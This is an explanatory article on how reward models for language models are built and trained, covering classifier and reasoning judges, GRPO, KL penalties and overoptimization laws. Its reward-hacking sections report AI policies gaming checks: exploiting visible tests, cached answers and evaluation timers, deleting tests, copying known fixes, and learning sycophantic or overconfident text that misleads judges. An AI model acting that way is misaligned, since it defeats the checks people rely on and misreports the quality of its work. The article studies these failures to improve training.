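# Training reward models by reinforcement learning, and how they compare with classifiers

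## What reward models do and the two main ways to build them

A reward model scores a language model's responses so that training can make high-scoring kinds of response more common. Researchers call the language model being trained the policy. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system makes attempts, receives a score for each one, and shifts toward whatever scored higher. Most reward models have been classifiers, which here means language models whose output layer returns a single score. Since 2025, many developers have turned to language models that write an assessment before giving a verdict, and have trained these with reinforcement learning too.

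Writing out reasoning takes far more computing time than producing a single score, so it is worth doing only if it improves the reward model. Any improvement might come from the reasoning itself or from the reinforcement learning. A gain on a benchmark is also weak evidence that the reward model is useful until someone trains a policy on it and checks whether the policy improved.

### Why open-ended tasks need a learned reward

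For some tasks, an ordinary program can supply the reward by comparing the final answer to a math problem with the known answer, or by running code against tests. No such check exists for advice, explanations or short stories. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that open-ended generation makes up 56.4% of real use. A training run produces far too many responses for people to rate by hand, so developers collect human preferences once, train a model to predict them, and use that model to score the responses.

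In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared reward models with answer checkers. They trained the same 4-billion-parameter model several times, each time on 5,000 prompts with the same optimizer, and changed only the prompts and the source of the reward. The untrained model scored 4.3% on AlpacaEval 2, a test of conversational quality. Training on competition math with an answer checker raised that to 29.9%, and training on chat prompts with a reward model raised it to 61.2%. Both the prompts and the reward contributed to the difference between those two runs. Replacing the checker with the reward model raised the score only from 29.9% to 34.3% on the math prompts, but from 35.1% to 47.8% on broader questions from the web. A learned reward seems to help most where one answer can be better than another in ways that an answer checker ignores. However, a language model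 also graded AlpacaEval, so these gains are by another model's standard.

### One training step

*DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) describes a training loop that much later work has adopted. Each step starts from a prompt, such as a request for a story about a lighthouse keeper. The policy writes several responses, which differ because it picks each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random. The reward model scores every response. The algorithm converts the scores into advantages, which measure how far each response scored above or below the average. It then updates the policy to make the tokens in above-average responses more likely and those in below-average responses less likely. The next step uses the updated policy.

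The loop trains the policy only on scores for its own stories, not on examples of good ones, so a mistaken score shapes the policy as readily as an accurate one.

The reward model's compute use also matters in practice, since it must score every response in the loop. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta and Yale, used four nodes of eight GPUs to run its reasoning reward models and another four to train the policy. A run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours.

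### Classifier-style reward models

The classifier-style model, also called scalar or discriminative, starts as an ordinary language model, which normally ends in a layer that assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers usually replace this layer with a small linear one. The model then reads a prompt and a response, and the new layer turns its internal state at the last token into a single number, the score.

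The training data consist of preference pairs: a prompt, the response that an annotator chose, and the one the annotator rejected. Nobody knows what the correct scores are, so training needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are the two scores, and σ squeezes their difference into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss, which training tries to make small, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice:

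loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose the model scores the chosen response at 1.2 and the rejected one at 0.2. The difference of 1.0 gives a predicted preference of 73% for the chosen response and a loss of 0.31. If the annotator had chosen the other response, the predicted probability of that choice would have been 27% and the loss 1.31. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69 whichever response the annotator chooses. Over many pairs, training widens the score gaps that agree with the annotators' choices and narrows or reverses those that don't.

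The probability and the loss depend only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would also give 73%. A score of 1.2 is therefore meaningful only when compared with the score of another response to the same prompt.

### Generative reward models

A generative reward model keeps the language model's ordinary output layer and writes its verdict as text. *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple version, in which the input contains an instruction to pick the better response, the user's prompt, and two candidate responses. The model predicts the next token, "A" or "B", and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct letter. A model like this, which gives its verdict without reasoning first, is an answer-only judge.

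This judge is mathematically similar to a classifier. When only two letters are possible, the probability of "A" is again σ of a difference, this time between the model's raw outputs for the two letters. GRAM shows that its loss, with a common adjustment called label smoothing, equals the Bradley-Terry loss plus a regularization term. In practice, a classifier reads each response separately, whereas this judge reads the two side by side and can still follow written instructions and write text.

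Reasoning reward models use that ability. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) distinguishes an answer-only judge, which bases its verdict on the prompt and the two responses, from a "Thinking" judge, which first writes out its reasoning and then bases its verdict on that as well. The reasoning might check a calculation or list what the user asked for, and the verdict can then depend on the result. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this takes hundreds of tokens per judgment, compared with one for a classifier. Terminology varies. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the two forms probability-based and critique-based, and many authors use "LLM-as-a-judge" for either. A reward model that decides whether an answer or a proof is correct is usually called a verifier.

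Judges also differ in how many responses they evaluate at once. Pointwise judging scores one response alone, and pairwise judging picks the better of two. A classifier learns from pairs but scores pointwise. Liu and colleagues had most of their judges give each response a whole number from 0 to 9. For a finer signal, they averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each, so a judge putting 60% on a 7 and 40% on an 8 yields a reward of 7.4. They preferred pointwise scoring mainly because it requires fewer judgments. Eight responses need eight pointwise judgments, but comparing every pair takes 28, or 56 if each pair appears in both orders to cancel any bias toward the response shown first.

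Picking the better of two stories is easier than grading one on an absolute scale. Motwani and colleagues compare each response with all the others and set its reward to the share it beats, which takes many comparisons. The GRAM method needs fewer because it compares each response with only one reference response, in both orders, and averages the two probabilities.

### Generative, reasoning, and trained by reinforcement learning

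These three labels often apply to the same reward model, but one can apply without the others because they describe different things: the form of the output, what comes before the verdict, and how the model was trained to judge.

| Reward model | Writes its verdict as text | Reasons first | Learned to judge by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier, as in Lambert | No | No | No |
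| GRAM, from Wang, Gan and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Answer-only judges of Raychev and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Off-the-shelf Qwen3 models in thinking mode, a baseline in the same study | Yes | Yes | No |
| Thinking judges in the same study | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reasoning judges of Liu and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes, after distillation |

Comparing a standard classifier with a reasoning judge from the bottom rows changes all three properties at once, and even the more careful comparisons tend to change two. Raychev and colleagues trained their answer-only judges by supervised learning and their Thinking judges by reinforcement learning. They acknowledge that this compares two practical recipes and does not isolate the effect of reasoning. In the Meta and Yale study, the reasoning judges had a further advantage because their training began with distillation (supervised training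 on reasoning written by a stronger model), while the non-reasoning judges saw only that model's final scores.

The Fast-Slow model comes closer to a clean separation because a single network judges both ways. It can answer with its first token (the fast mode), which it learned through a Bradley-Terry loss, or reason first (the slow mode), which it learned through reinforcement learning. The 8-billion-parameter version averages 77.6 on three benchmarks in the fast mode and 84.2 in the slow mode. That gap could come from the reasoning, the reinforcement learning or both. But Wu and colleagues also tested the fast mode before and after the reinforcement learning, and its accuracy moved by no more than 0.7 points on any benchmark, so any sizable gain from that training appeared only when the model reasoned.

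None of these studies includes an answer-only judge trained directly by reinforcement learning. Such a judge would help show how much of a gain comes from the reasoning and how much from the training method.

### Group Relative Policy Optimization

The algorithm behind most of this work is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which Shao and colleagues introduced. It appears in two places. Developers use it to train policies on a reward model's scores, and they also use it to train reasoning reward models. In the latter case the prompt is a question with its candidate responses, each output is a written judgment, and the reward depends on whether the verdict matches the label. (Recipes for training judges come later, with DeepSeek-GRM, RM-R1 and RRM.)

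GRPO samples a group of outputs for the same prompt and computes an advantage for each:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If a reward model judges the same pair eight times, six judgments might match the label and earn +1, while the other two miss it and earn −1. The mean reward is then 0.5, so the correct judgments are 0.5 above it and the wrong ones 1.5 below. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, √((6 × 0.25 + 2 × 2.25) / 8) = √0.75 ≈ 0.87. Dividing each distance by the standard deviation gives an advantage of 0.58 for each correct judgment and −1.73 for each wrong one, so the two wrong judgments together have as much weight in the update as the six correct ones. The update applies each judgment's advantage to every token in that judgment.

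Rare outcomes thus receive large weights. In *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) use the same rewards of +1 and −1 and show that one success among sixteen attempts has an advantage of 3.87. They object that a lucky guess receives the same weight as a sound solution. Their examples are math problems and search tasks, but the objection applies fairly strongly to a pairwise judge, which chooses between only two verdicts and would earn the reward half the time by flipping a coin.

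If all eight judgments are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) calls these zero-variance prompts, and they can be common. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) analyzes a run with groups of four in which 69% of the logged groups gave no signal. Larger groups reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. If a judge gets a particular pair right 90% of the time, its verdicts will all be correct in 66% of groups of four and 43% of groups of eight.

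Classifier scores seldom tie exactly, but dividing by the standard deviation can make noise in the reward model look like a strong preference. A group whose scores differ by a hundredth of a point ends up with advantages as large as a group whose scores differ by several points. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes how variants of GRPO treat this step differently. Dr. GRPO, which Motwani and colleagues use, subtracts the mean and skips the division.

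### The KL penalty and best-of-n selection

A reward model is most trustworthy on responses like those it learned from, and training pulls the policy away from them. The standard restraint is a penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Training then maximizes

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

where the reference is usually a frozen copy of the policy from before the reinforcement learning, and β sets the price of moving away from it. Shao and colleagues estimate the divergence token by token. If q is the reference model's probability for a token divided by the policy's, the estimate is q − log q − 1. It is zero where the two models agree, and 0.19 where the policy has doubled a token's probability. They set β at 0.04. The usual purpose of the penalty is to hold back overoptimization, the stage at which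 the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls.

Liu and colleagues left the penalty out by default because they did not see it improve performance, and Yin and colleagues also set β to zero. Any reward hacking in these runs happened without the usual restraint, which matters when comparing them with older experiments.

Best-of-n selection uses a reward model without changing the policy. The policy writes n responses, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the top one. Motwani and colleagues tried this on short fiction, with the policy acting as its own judge. With GPT-5.2 as referee, the selected stories beat single draws more than half the time from n = 2 upward, and the margin grew with n. Best-of-n is also an easy way for researchers to stress-test a reward model, because a larger n produces more responses that score well by mistake, along with more that deserve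 their high scores.

### Static accuracy and gold evaluators

The quickest way to evaluate a reward model is to measure its static accuracy, which is how often it agrees with the labels on a fixed test set. Random guessing scores 50% when the model has to pick the better of two responses. RewardBench, the first benchmark built to evaluate reward models, measures static accuracy. Such tests take little compute and are easy to repeat.

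They leave out what happens in training, where the responses come from a policy that is changing to score higher. Raychev and colleagues tested their judges on pairs of stories written by people, then used the same judges to train policies on stories the policies wrote themselves. Agreement on the first set may not carry over to the second. The pattern of a judge's errors also matters, not just how often it errs. Errors scattered at random over a tenth of all pairs mostly cancel out, but if the same number of errors all favor one trick, the policy can learn to use it.

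To tell whether a policy has really improved, researchers need a measure separate from the reward model that trained it. Human ratings at every stage would be slow and expensive, so many experiments use a gold evaluator, a stronger model whose judgments stand in for true quality. It labels the training data for the smaller reward models and later grades the resulting policies. Researchers can then plot the reward model's score against the gold score to see where they diverge.

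Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model, as the gold evaluator. Raychev and colleagues trained their own from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, using 21,000 pairs of stories ranked by Reddit votes. It matched the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. It therefore differs from readers' votes on about one pair in five even before any policy is optimized against it, and it may be less reliable on the stories a trained policy produces. A policy can also learn to fool the gold evaluator, as happened in the Meta and Yale experiment.

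### Two kinds of reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) divides it into reward gaming and reward tampering. In reward gaming, the reward function gives a high score to behavior that nobody wanted. In reward tampering, the system interferes with the process that computes the reward, for instance by altering the code or the stored score. Better reward models can in principle prevent gaming, but the paper lists whether they can do so in practice among the biggest open questions. Tampering bypasses the reward model, so preventing it may require more secure software and hardware.

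The 2018 paper acknowledged that the known cases of tampering were somewhat contrived. Its example was a video game that lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game. Coding agents have since made the problem common. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites reports from the evaluation organization METR that leading models have exploited visible tests, cached answers and evaluation timers. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) examines training environments built from public software projects, in which an agent must fix a known bug and hidden tests decide the reward. If the builders leave the project's later history in place, the agent can look up the real fix and copy it. The tests then correctly pass, because the copied code works. Removing the history would therefore help, but a more accurate grader of the final code would not.

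The boundary is not always sharp, and *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes its own similar categories as somewhat overlapping. An agent that writes code to recognize the test inputs is exploiting a weak reward, which better tests could fix, while an agent that deletes the tests is tampering.

A policy can exploit a learned reward model just by writing text, with no access to files or code, while the reward model runs exactly as its developers built it. The experiments on classifiers and reasoning judges concern this kind of hacking. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey from Fudan University, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) trace much of it to compressing many human values into a single score. Annotators tend to approve of an authoritative tone or neat formatting, so the reward model learns to score those features highly, and they are easier for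 the policy to produce than better answers.

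## How policies exploit classifier-style reward models

A policy trained against a classifier usually improves for a while before it starts to exploit the classifier's mistakes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured where the improvement stops and how much of it the policy then loses. The OpenAI study used GPT-3 models that are long out of date, but later studies, including the main ones on reasoning judges, copied its design.

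### A gold model in place of human raters

Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project that trained GPT-3 to follow instructions, as the gold evaluator. A policy wrote pairs of responses to the same prompts, and the response with the higher gold score counted as preferred. The researchers kept a tenth of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for testing.

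They then trained smaller classifiers, which they called proxies, on the gold model's choices. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and tracked both the proxy's score and the gold model's. They did this separately with best-of-n selection and with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm older than GRPO. Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty.

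One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 responses, the one that scored highest with a 12-million-parameter proxy was "A sponge", at 0.23, and it scored 0.48 with the gold model. Out of 100, the highest was a muddled sentence about a tornado, which scored 0.90 with the proxy and −0.34 with the gold model. The gold model also makes mistakes. Out of 30,000, the proxy's highest-scoring response was about a pothole, and it scored 0.55 with the gold model, higher than the sponge. The conclusions therefore rest on averages over many prompts. The experiment also doesn't measure any gap between the gold model's labels and what people want, as the researchers acknowledge.

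### Two laws for the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the initial one. The initial policy has d = 0 and, by definition, a gold reward of 0. Two formulas fitted the results:

best-of-n: gold reward = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(a − b log d)

The logarithm is natural. The constants a and b depend on the proxy and the optimization method. A larger a means faster gains, and a larger b means an earlier decline.

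In the reinforcement learning law, the gold reward peaks where its slope, a − b − b log d, equals zero. With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.3, the peak is at log d = 0.7 / 0.3 ≈ 2.33, or d ≈ 10. The reward returns to zero at log d = 1 / 0.3 ≈ 3.33, or d ≈ 28.

| d | KL divergence (d²) | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 9 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 100 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 400 | 2.0 |
| 28 | 784 | 0.0 |

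At d = 28 the policy is no better than before training. The proxy's score does not show this, because in the experiment it eventually grew roughly in proportion to d. At that rate, it would be nearly three times as high at d = 28 as at the peak.

The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n law using values of n up to 1,000, then used it to correctly predict the gold reward for n up to 60,000. They trust the reinforcement learning law less near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

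Reinforcement learning also needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n selection to achieve the same improvement. The divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is only about 10 even at n = 60,000. A given value of d therefore represents different amounts of optimization in the two methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against the proxy's score instead of d, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

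### What moved the peak

Larger proxies were more robust to optimization. In the reinforcement learning runs, b fell steadily as the proxy grew, while a stayed about the same. Small changes in b have a large effect. In the example above, lowering b from 0.3 to 0.25 moves the peak from d ≈ 10 to d ≈ 20 and raises its height from 3.1 to 5.0.

More data also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. The loss is 0.693 when all scores are equal. Training once on 2,000 comparisons lowered it to 0.686, and going through the same comparisons four times lowered it only to 0.684. Training once on 8,000 distinct comparisons lowered it to 0.655, and that proxy also led to clearly better responses.

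A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. The researchers tried only these two sizes.

They also found weak evidence that proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons resist optimization equally well, whether they reached that loss through a larger model or more data. If this holds, static tests could help predict how well a proxy resists optimization. However, all these proxies were classifiers of the same design and learned from the same gold model, so the finding may not extend to comparisons between classifiers and reasoning judges.

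### Tests on newer models

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with current models. The gold evaluator was a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model, and the proxies were Qwen3 classifiers with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The researchers varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 because Gao and colleagues had found no clean law for the effect of data. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n selection reached on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192.

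The peak grew very slowly, in line with √log M, which rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 as the number of comparisons M goes from 600 to 300,000. Aouad and colleagues explain this with a simple model. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, so at best a policy can use the data to pick the best of about 2M. If the quality of responses follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of m responses is on average no more than σ√(2 log m) above the mean. Limiting the KL divergence to K imposes a similar ceiling of σ√(2K). The policy can't exceed the lower of the two ceilings, so the KL limit should grow roughly with log M. A looser limit adds risk without any prospect of further gain.

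The law also held when the team added enough noise to change about a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, though, √log M barely fitted better than log M (R² of 0.992 against 0.990), so the diminishing returns are more certain than the exact formula. The team didn't train a policy. Besides best-of-n, they only calculated how an idealized form of reinforcement learning would reweight responses they had already sampled, which doesn't test the 2022 law for reinforcement learning.

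Training without a separate reward model does not avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studied methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which train the policy directly on preference pairs. Wang and colleagues report in their survey of reward hacking that these methods degrade in a similar way once the policy has moved far enough from its starting point.

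### Why a small error rate becomes a large one

Suppose that one response in a thousand has a flaw that makes the reward model score it above every sound response. A test set of 1,000 random responses would contain about one such response, so the flaw would hardly affect static accuracy. But best-of-n selection picks a flawed response whenever the n responses include one. The probability of that is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 1.6% for n = 16, 9.5% for n = 100 and 63% for n = 1,000.

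Reinforcement learning can exploit a rare flaw with fewer than a thousand samples per prompt, because each update makes flawed responses more common in the next batch. GRPO can speed this up, since a rare high score in a group gets an especially large advantage. In theory, the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(score/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the results to sum to one. If flawed responses score 1.4 points higher than others and β is 0.2, their probability relative to the others grows by a factor of e⁷, or about 1,100. Their share of responses then rises from 0.1% to about 52%.

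This example assumes that the reward model always errs in the same direction. Random errors do less damage. Gao and colleagues discuss the difference in terms of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the proxy's score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve, then each extra point of score brings on average

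Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

points of true quality. With a quarter as much variance in the noise as in the quality, that comes to 0.8 points. The policy improves less than its score suggests, but it never gets worse.

Something other than this kind of noise must therefore cause a decline. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to responses unlike any in the training data. If longer answers are always better in those data, the proxy may learn to reward length itself, even when the extra words no longer help. Gao and colleagues did not expect their policies to be able to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and they warned that the laws might not hold for models that can.

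### What classifiers get wrong

Length is the best-known example, and attempts to fix it have sometimes gone too far. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five classifiers, four of them at or near the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard and one older model. They paired wrong answers to school math problems with correct ones, which were either concise (171 words on average) or padded to 477 words. The older classifier did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise, but usually chose the correct answer when it was padded. Several newer classifiers, whose developers had selected the training data to remove a preference for length, had the opposite bias and sometimes ranked a wrong answer above a correct but wordy one. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out that longer answers sometimes contain more information, so removing the preference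 entirely is not the right goal.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on responses rewritten to exaggerate one feature at a time. The models chose the version formatted as a list 89.5% of the time and the wordier version 60.1% of the time. People mostly preferred the lists too, and the models disagreed with the majority of human raters on only about 15% of those pairs. On jargon and vague language, they disagreed with people more than half the time. The paper traces some of these preferences to the training data. When only one of two responses used jargon, annotators had chosen the one with jargon 54.4% of the time, and training can turn that slight preference into a much stronger one.

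Classifiers also reward a confident tone. When Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers, the classifiers' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Among wrong answers, all five classifiers scored the confident version above the hedged one more often than not. Training on such scores rewards a policy for sounding certain, whether or not it is right.

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, persists even in strong classifiers. Fein and colleagues took questions that each classifier could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The classifiers then favored the wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time. The leader on RewardBench 2 did so 31% of the time, and another high-ranking model 58%. Language models that write their verdicts may be no better. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested three, which preferred sycophantic responses about 75%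 to 85% of the time, while people preferred them about 50% of the time.

Superficial edits to the text can also change which response a reward model prefers. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 changes to the RewardBench test set that should not affect which response is better, such as paraphrases, typing errors and extra spaces. In RewardBench's math problems, every correct solution put the answer in a box and every wrong one put it under a heading. When the researchers swapped the two formats, one reward model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%, apparently because it had learned to favor boxed answers. The classifier that was most accurate on the original test lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes, so rankings on such benchmarks may be unreliable. Generative reward models had similar drops in accuracy.

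The last weakness concerns responses unlike the training data, and accuracy on ordinary test data cannot reveal it. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 classifiers at each of three sizes on the same preferences, varying only the random seeds. Their accuracy on ordinary test data was nearly identical. At the largest size, it averaged 71.4% on summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet two classifiers with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time about which of the same 16 responses was best. Their agreement fell further as the researchers trained a policy against one of them.

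Correcting one bias can strengthen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an experiment in which training a policy to exploit either length or sycophancy increased both. Fein and colleagues found the direction in a classifier's internal state that corresponds to a bias and subtracted it. This reduced the length and hedging biases with almost no loss of accuracy on RewardBench 2. It failed for sycophancy because the classifiers also became less likely to agree with users who were right. The length correction raised the accuracy of best-of-64 selection on math problems only slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

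### What KL penalties achieve

In the 2022 experiment, a KL penalty worked much like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues compared several penalty strengths and found that the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. At the same distance, the penalty widened the gap between the proxy's score and the gold reward by raising only the proxy's score. They cautioned that other training settings might give different results. Liu and colleagues tested the penalty again in 2026 with answer-only judges in the Meta and Yale experiment.

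Under the formula for the best policy with a penalty, doubling β to 0.4 in the earlier example cuts the flaw's share of responses from 52% to about 3%. But it holds back a real improvement worth 1.4 points just as strongly, because the penalty applies equally to deserved and mistaken scores. The penalty can prevent a collapse if developers choose the right strength, but they need some idea of where true quality peaks to choose it.

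Retraining the reward model on fresh responses deals with the errors more directly. According to Gao and colleagues, splitting a run into k equal stages and training a new reward model for each adds b × d × log k to the gold reward. In the worked example, two stages would raise the gold reward at d = 28 from zero to 5.8. This assumes that a and b stay the same at every stage, and the law must fail if the stages become too short. Wang and colleagues report a later analysis in which retraining slowed overoptimization, but each round helped less than the one before.

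### Ensembles and the errors they share

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, in the hope that they make different mistakes. Suppose five classifiers score a bad response at 3, 0, 0, 0 and 0. Using only the first classifier would give the response a reward of 3, but using the median gives it 0. If all five score it at 3, the median is also 3, and the ensemble still rewards the bad response.

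Eisenstein and colleagues at Google compared two kinds of five-member ensemble. In one, the classifiers shared the same pretraining and differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning. In the other, each classifier was pretrained separately, which takes far more compute. Because Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero point, the researchers added a term to the loss that kept each classifier's scores centered near zero, so that scores from different classifiers could be compared.

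Both kinds of ensemble helped. In best-of-n selection on summaries, a larger reward model scored the chosen summary higher than the original policy's 85.3% of the time with a single classifier, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared pretraining, and 90% with one whose members were pretrained separately. During reinforcement learning, separate pretraining also made it much rarer for quality to fall while the training reward rose. Coste and colleagues, who used synthetic labels, had earlier been more optimistic about ensembles than these results on human preferences justify.

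Every ensemble still had errors that all its members shared. About 8% of the responses in the assistant training data were lists, and the rate was the same for preferred and rejected responses. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble, about half of the policy's responses were lists. Policies trained for summary quality wrote summaries that doubled in length, while those trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, presumably because this reduced the chance of errors. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the members agree on responses far from the training data, where they should be uncertain, because they all extrapolate in the same direction.

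*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows mathematically that if the ensemble members' errors average out to zero, the gold reward of the resulting policy approaches the best achievable value as the ensemble grows. The shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n members, so quadrupling the ensemble halves it. If the members share a bias, a larger ensemble only brings the policy closer to what that bias rewards. Shared errors therefore still have to be found, which is the aim of adversarial training.

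Language models used as judges can share errors, just as classifiers can. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), several language models judged a policy's solutions to school math problems, and their combined judgment served as the reward. This reward was smoother than a single judge's, and accuracy rose at first. With further training, the reward kept rising but accuracy fell, because the policy had learned to write in ways that misled all the judges at once.

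## Training reward models by reinforcement learning: DeepSeek-GRM, RM-R1 and RRM

Language models can reason before they give a verdict, but off-the-shelf models are unreliable judges. In the spring of 2025, several research groups began using reinforcement learning to train models as judges. In their experiments, reasoning helped most on math and code, and reinforcement learning helped most when the model had not already learned to judge from examples.

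### Judging as a task with a checkable answer

Reasoning judges usually learn from the same kind of preference pairs as classifiers. The model writes several judgments of each pair, each ending with a verdict in a fixed format. A program extracts the verdicts and compares them with the pair's label. Judgments whose verdict matches the label are rewarded, and GRPO uses the rewards to update the model. Nobody has to write or grade the reasoning. Over many pairs, the kinds of reasoning that tend to lead to the right verdict should become more common.

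This is outcome-only reinforcement learning, because the reward depends only on the verdict. A judgment that reaches the right verdict through bad reasoning gets the same reward as one with sound reasoning.

Some teams reward a match with +1 and a mismatch with −1, while others use 1 and 0. GRPO's advantages are the same under either scheme, so the choice should hardly matter. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, tested adding a penalty for wrong verdicts. The judge's score fell from 48.3 to 42.0 on one test of 205 pairs and rose from 42.0 to 44.9 on another of 350. On RewardBench, with about 3,000 pairs, it changed by only 0.3. The changes on the small tests probably reflect chance differences between training runs, so gains of a few points on such tests are weak evidence.

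The labels can come from how the pairs are built rather than from people. J1 was trained on 22,000 synthetic pairs. For chat prompts, a language model slightly altered the user's request, and its answer to the altered version served as the worse response. For competition math, the worse response was a solution with the wrong final answer.

Flawed labels or data are a problem because a judge can earn the reward by any method that predicts the label. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, found an example in a popular set of 80,000 preference pairs released by the developer Skywork. In about 30% of the data, the rejected responses consistently contained a marker that opens a chat turn and the accepted ones did not, so a judge could get all of these pairs right by looking for the marker. They removed that part of the data before training.

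### What the judges write before a verdict

When a user asks for advice, there is no correct answer to compare the responses with, so a judge needs criteria. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, trained a 27-billion-parameter judge, DeepSeek-GRM, to write its own criteria. The judge lists principles suited to the request, critiques each response against them, and then gives each response a whole-number score from 1 to 10. They call this scoring pointwise because every response gets its own score, but the judge can read several responses together.

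A preliminary test suggested that the choice of principles matters. The researchers had GPT-4o write principles and kept only those that led to scores matching the labels. Gemma-2-27B, the base model for DeepSeek-GRM, judged 59.1% of RewardBench's hard chat pairs correctly without principles, 64.0% with principles it wrote itself, and 68.0% with the filtered ones. GPT-4o gained nothing from its own unfiltered principles. The filter used the test questions' own labels, so a judge that has to choose principles without knowing the answers could not expect to reach 68.0%.

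Training DeepSeek-GRM took two stages. In the first, a larger DeepSeek model wrote three judgments for each training example. The researchers discarded the wrong judgments, and dropped any example the model had judged correctly all three times as too easy. They also tried telling the model which response was best. This produced usable judgments for harder examples, but the model sometimes skipped the analysis. They then trained the 27-billion-parameter model on the remaining 186,000 judgments, mixed with about a million general instruction examples, to teach it the judgment format.

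The second stage was GRPO on 237,000 examples, with four judgments per example. A judgment received a reward of +1 if it scored the response labeled best strictly higher than all the others, and −1 otherwise, including when there was a tie for first place. The KL penalty's strength, β, was 0.08, twice the value in *DeepSeekMath*. With weaker penalties, the judge's accuracy tended to collapse on some parts of the benchmarks, such as RewardBench's easy chat pairs.

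RM-R1, from Chen and colleagues at the University of Illinois and elsewhere, prompts the judge to classify the request first. For a chat request, the judge writes a rubric, weights each criterion, justifies the weights, and compares the two responses on each criterion. For a request involving math, code or multi-step logic, the judge solves the problem itself and checks both responses against its own solution.

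RM-R1 also started with distillation, on about 8,700 examples. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the reasoning, and about a quarter of its verdicts were wrong, mostly on hard chat requests. For the wrong ones, the researchers gave OpenAI's o3 the faulty reasoning and the correct answer and had it write a new justification. They then trained the model with GRPO on a further 64,000 pairs, having it write seven judgments for each.

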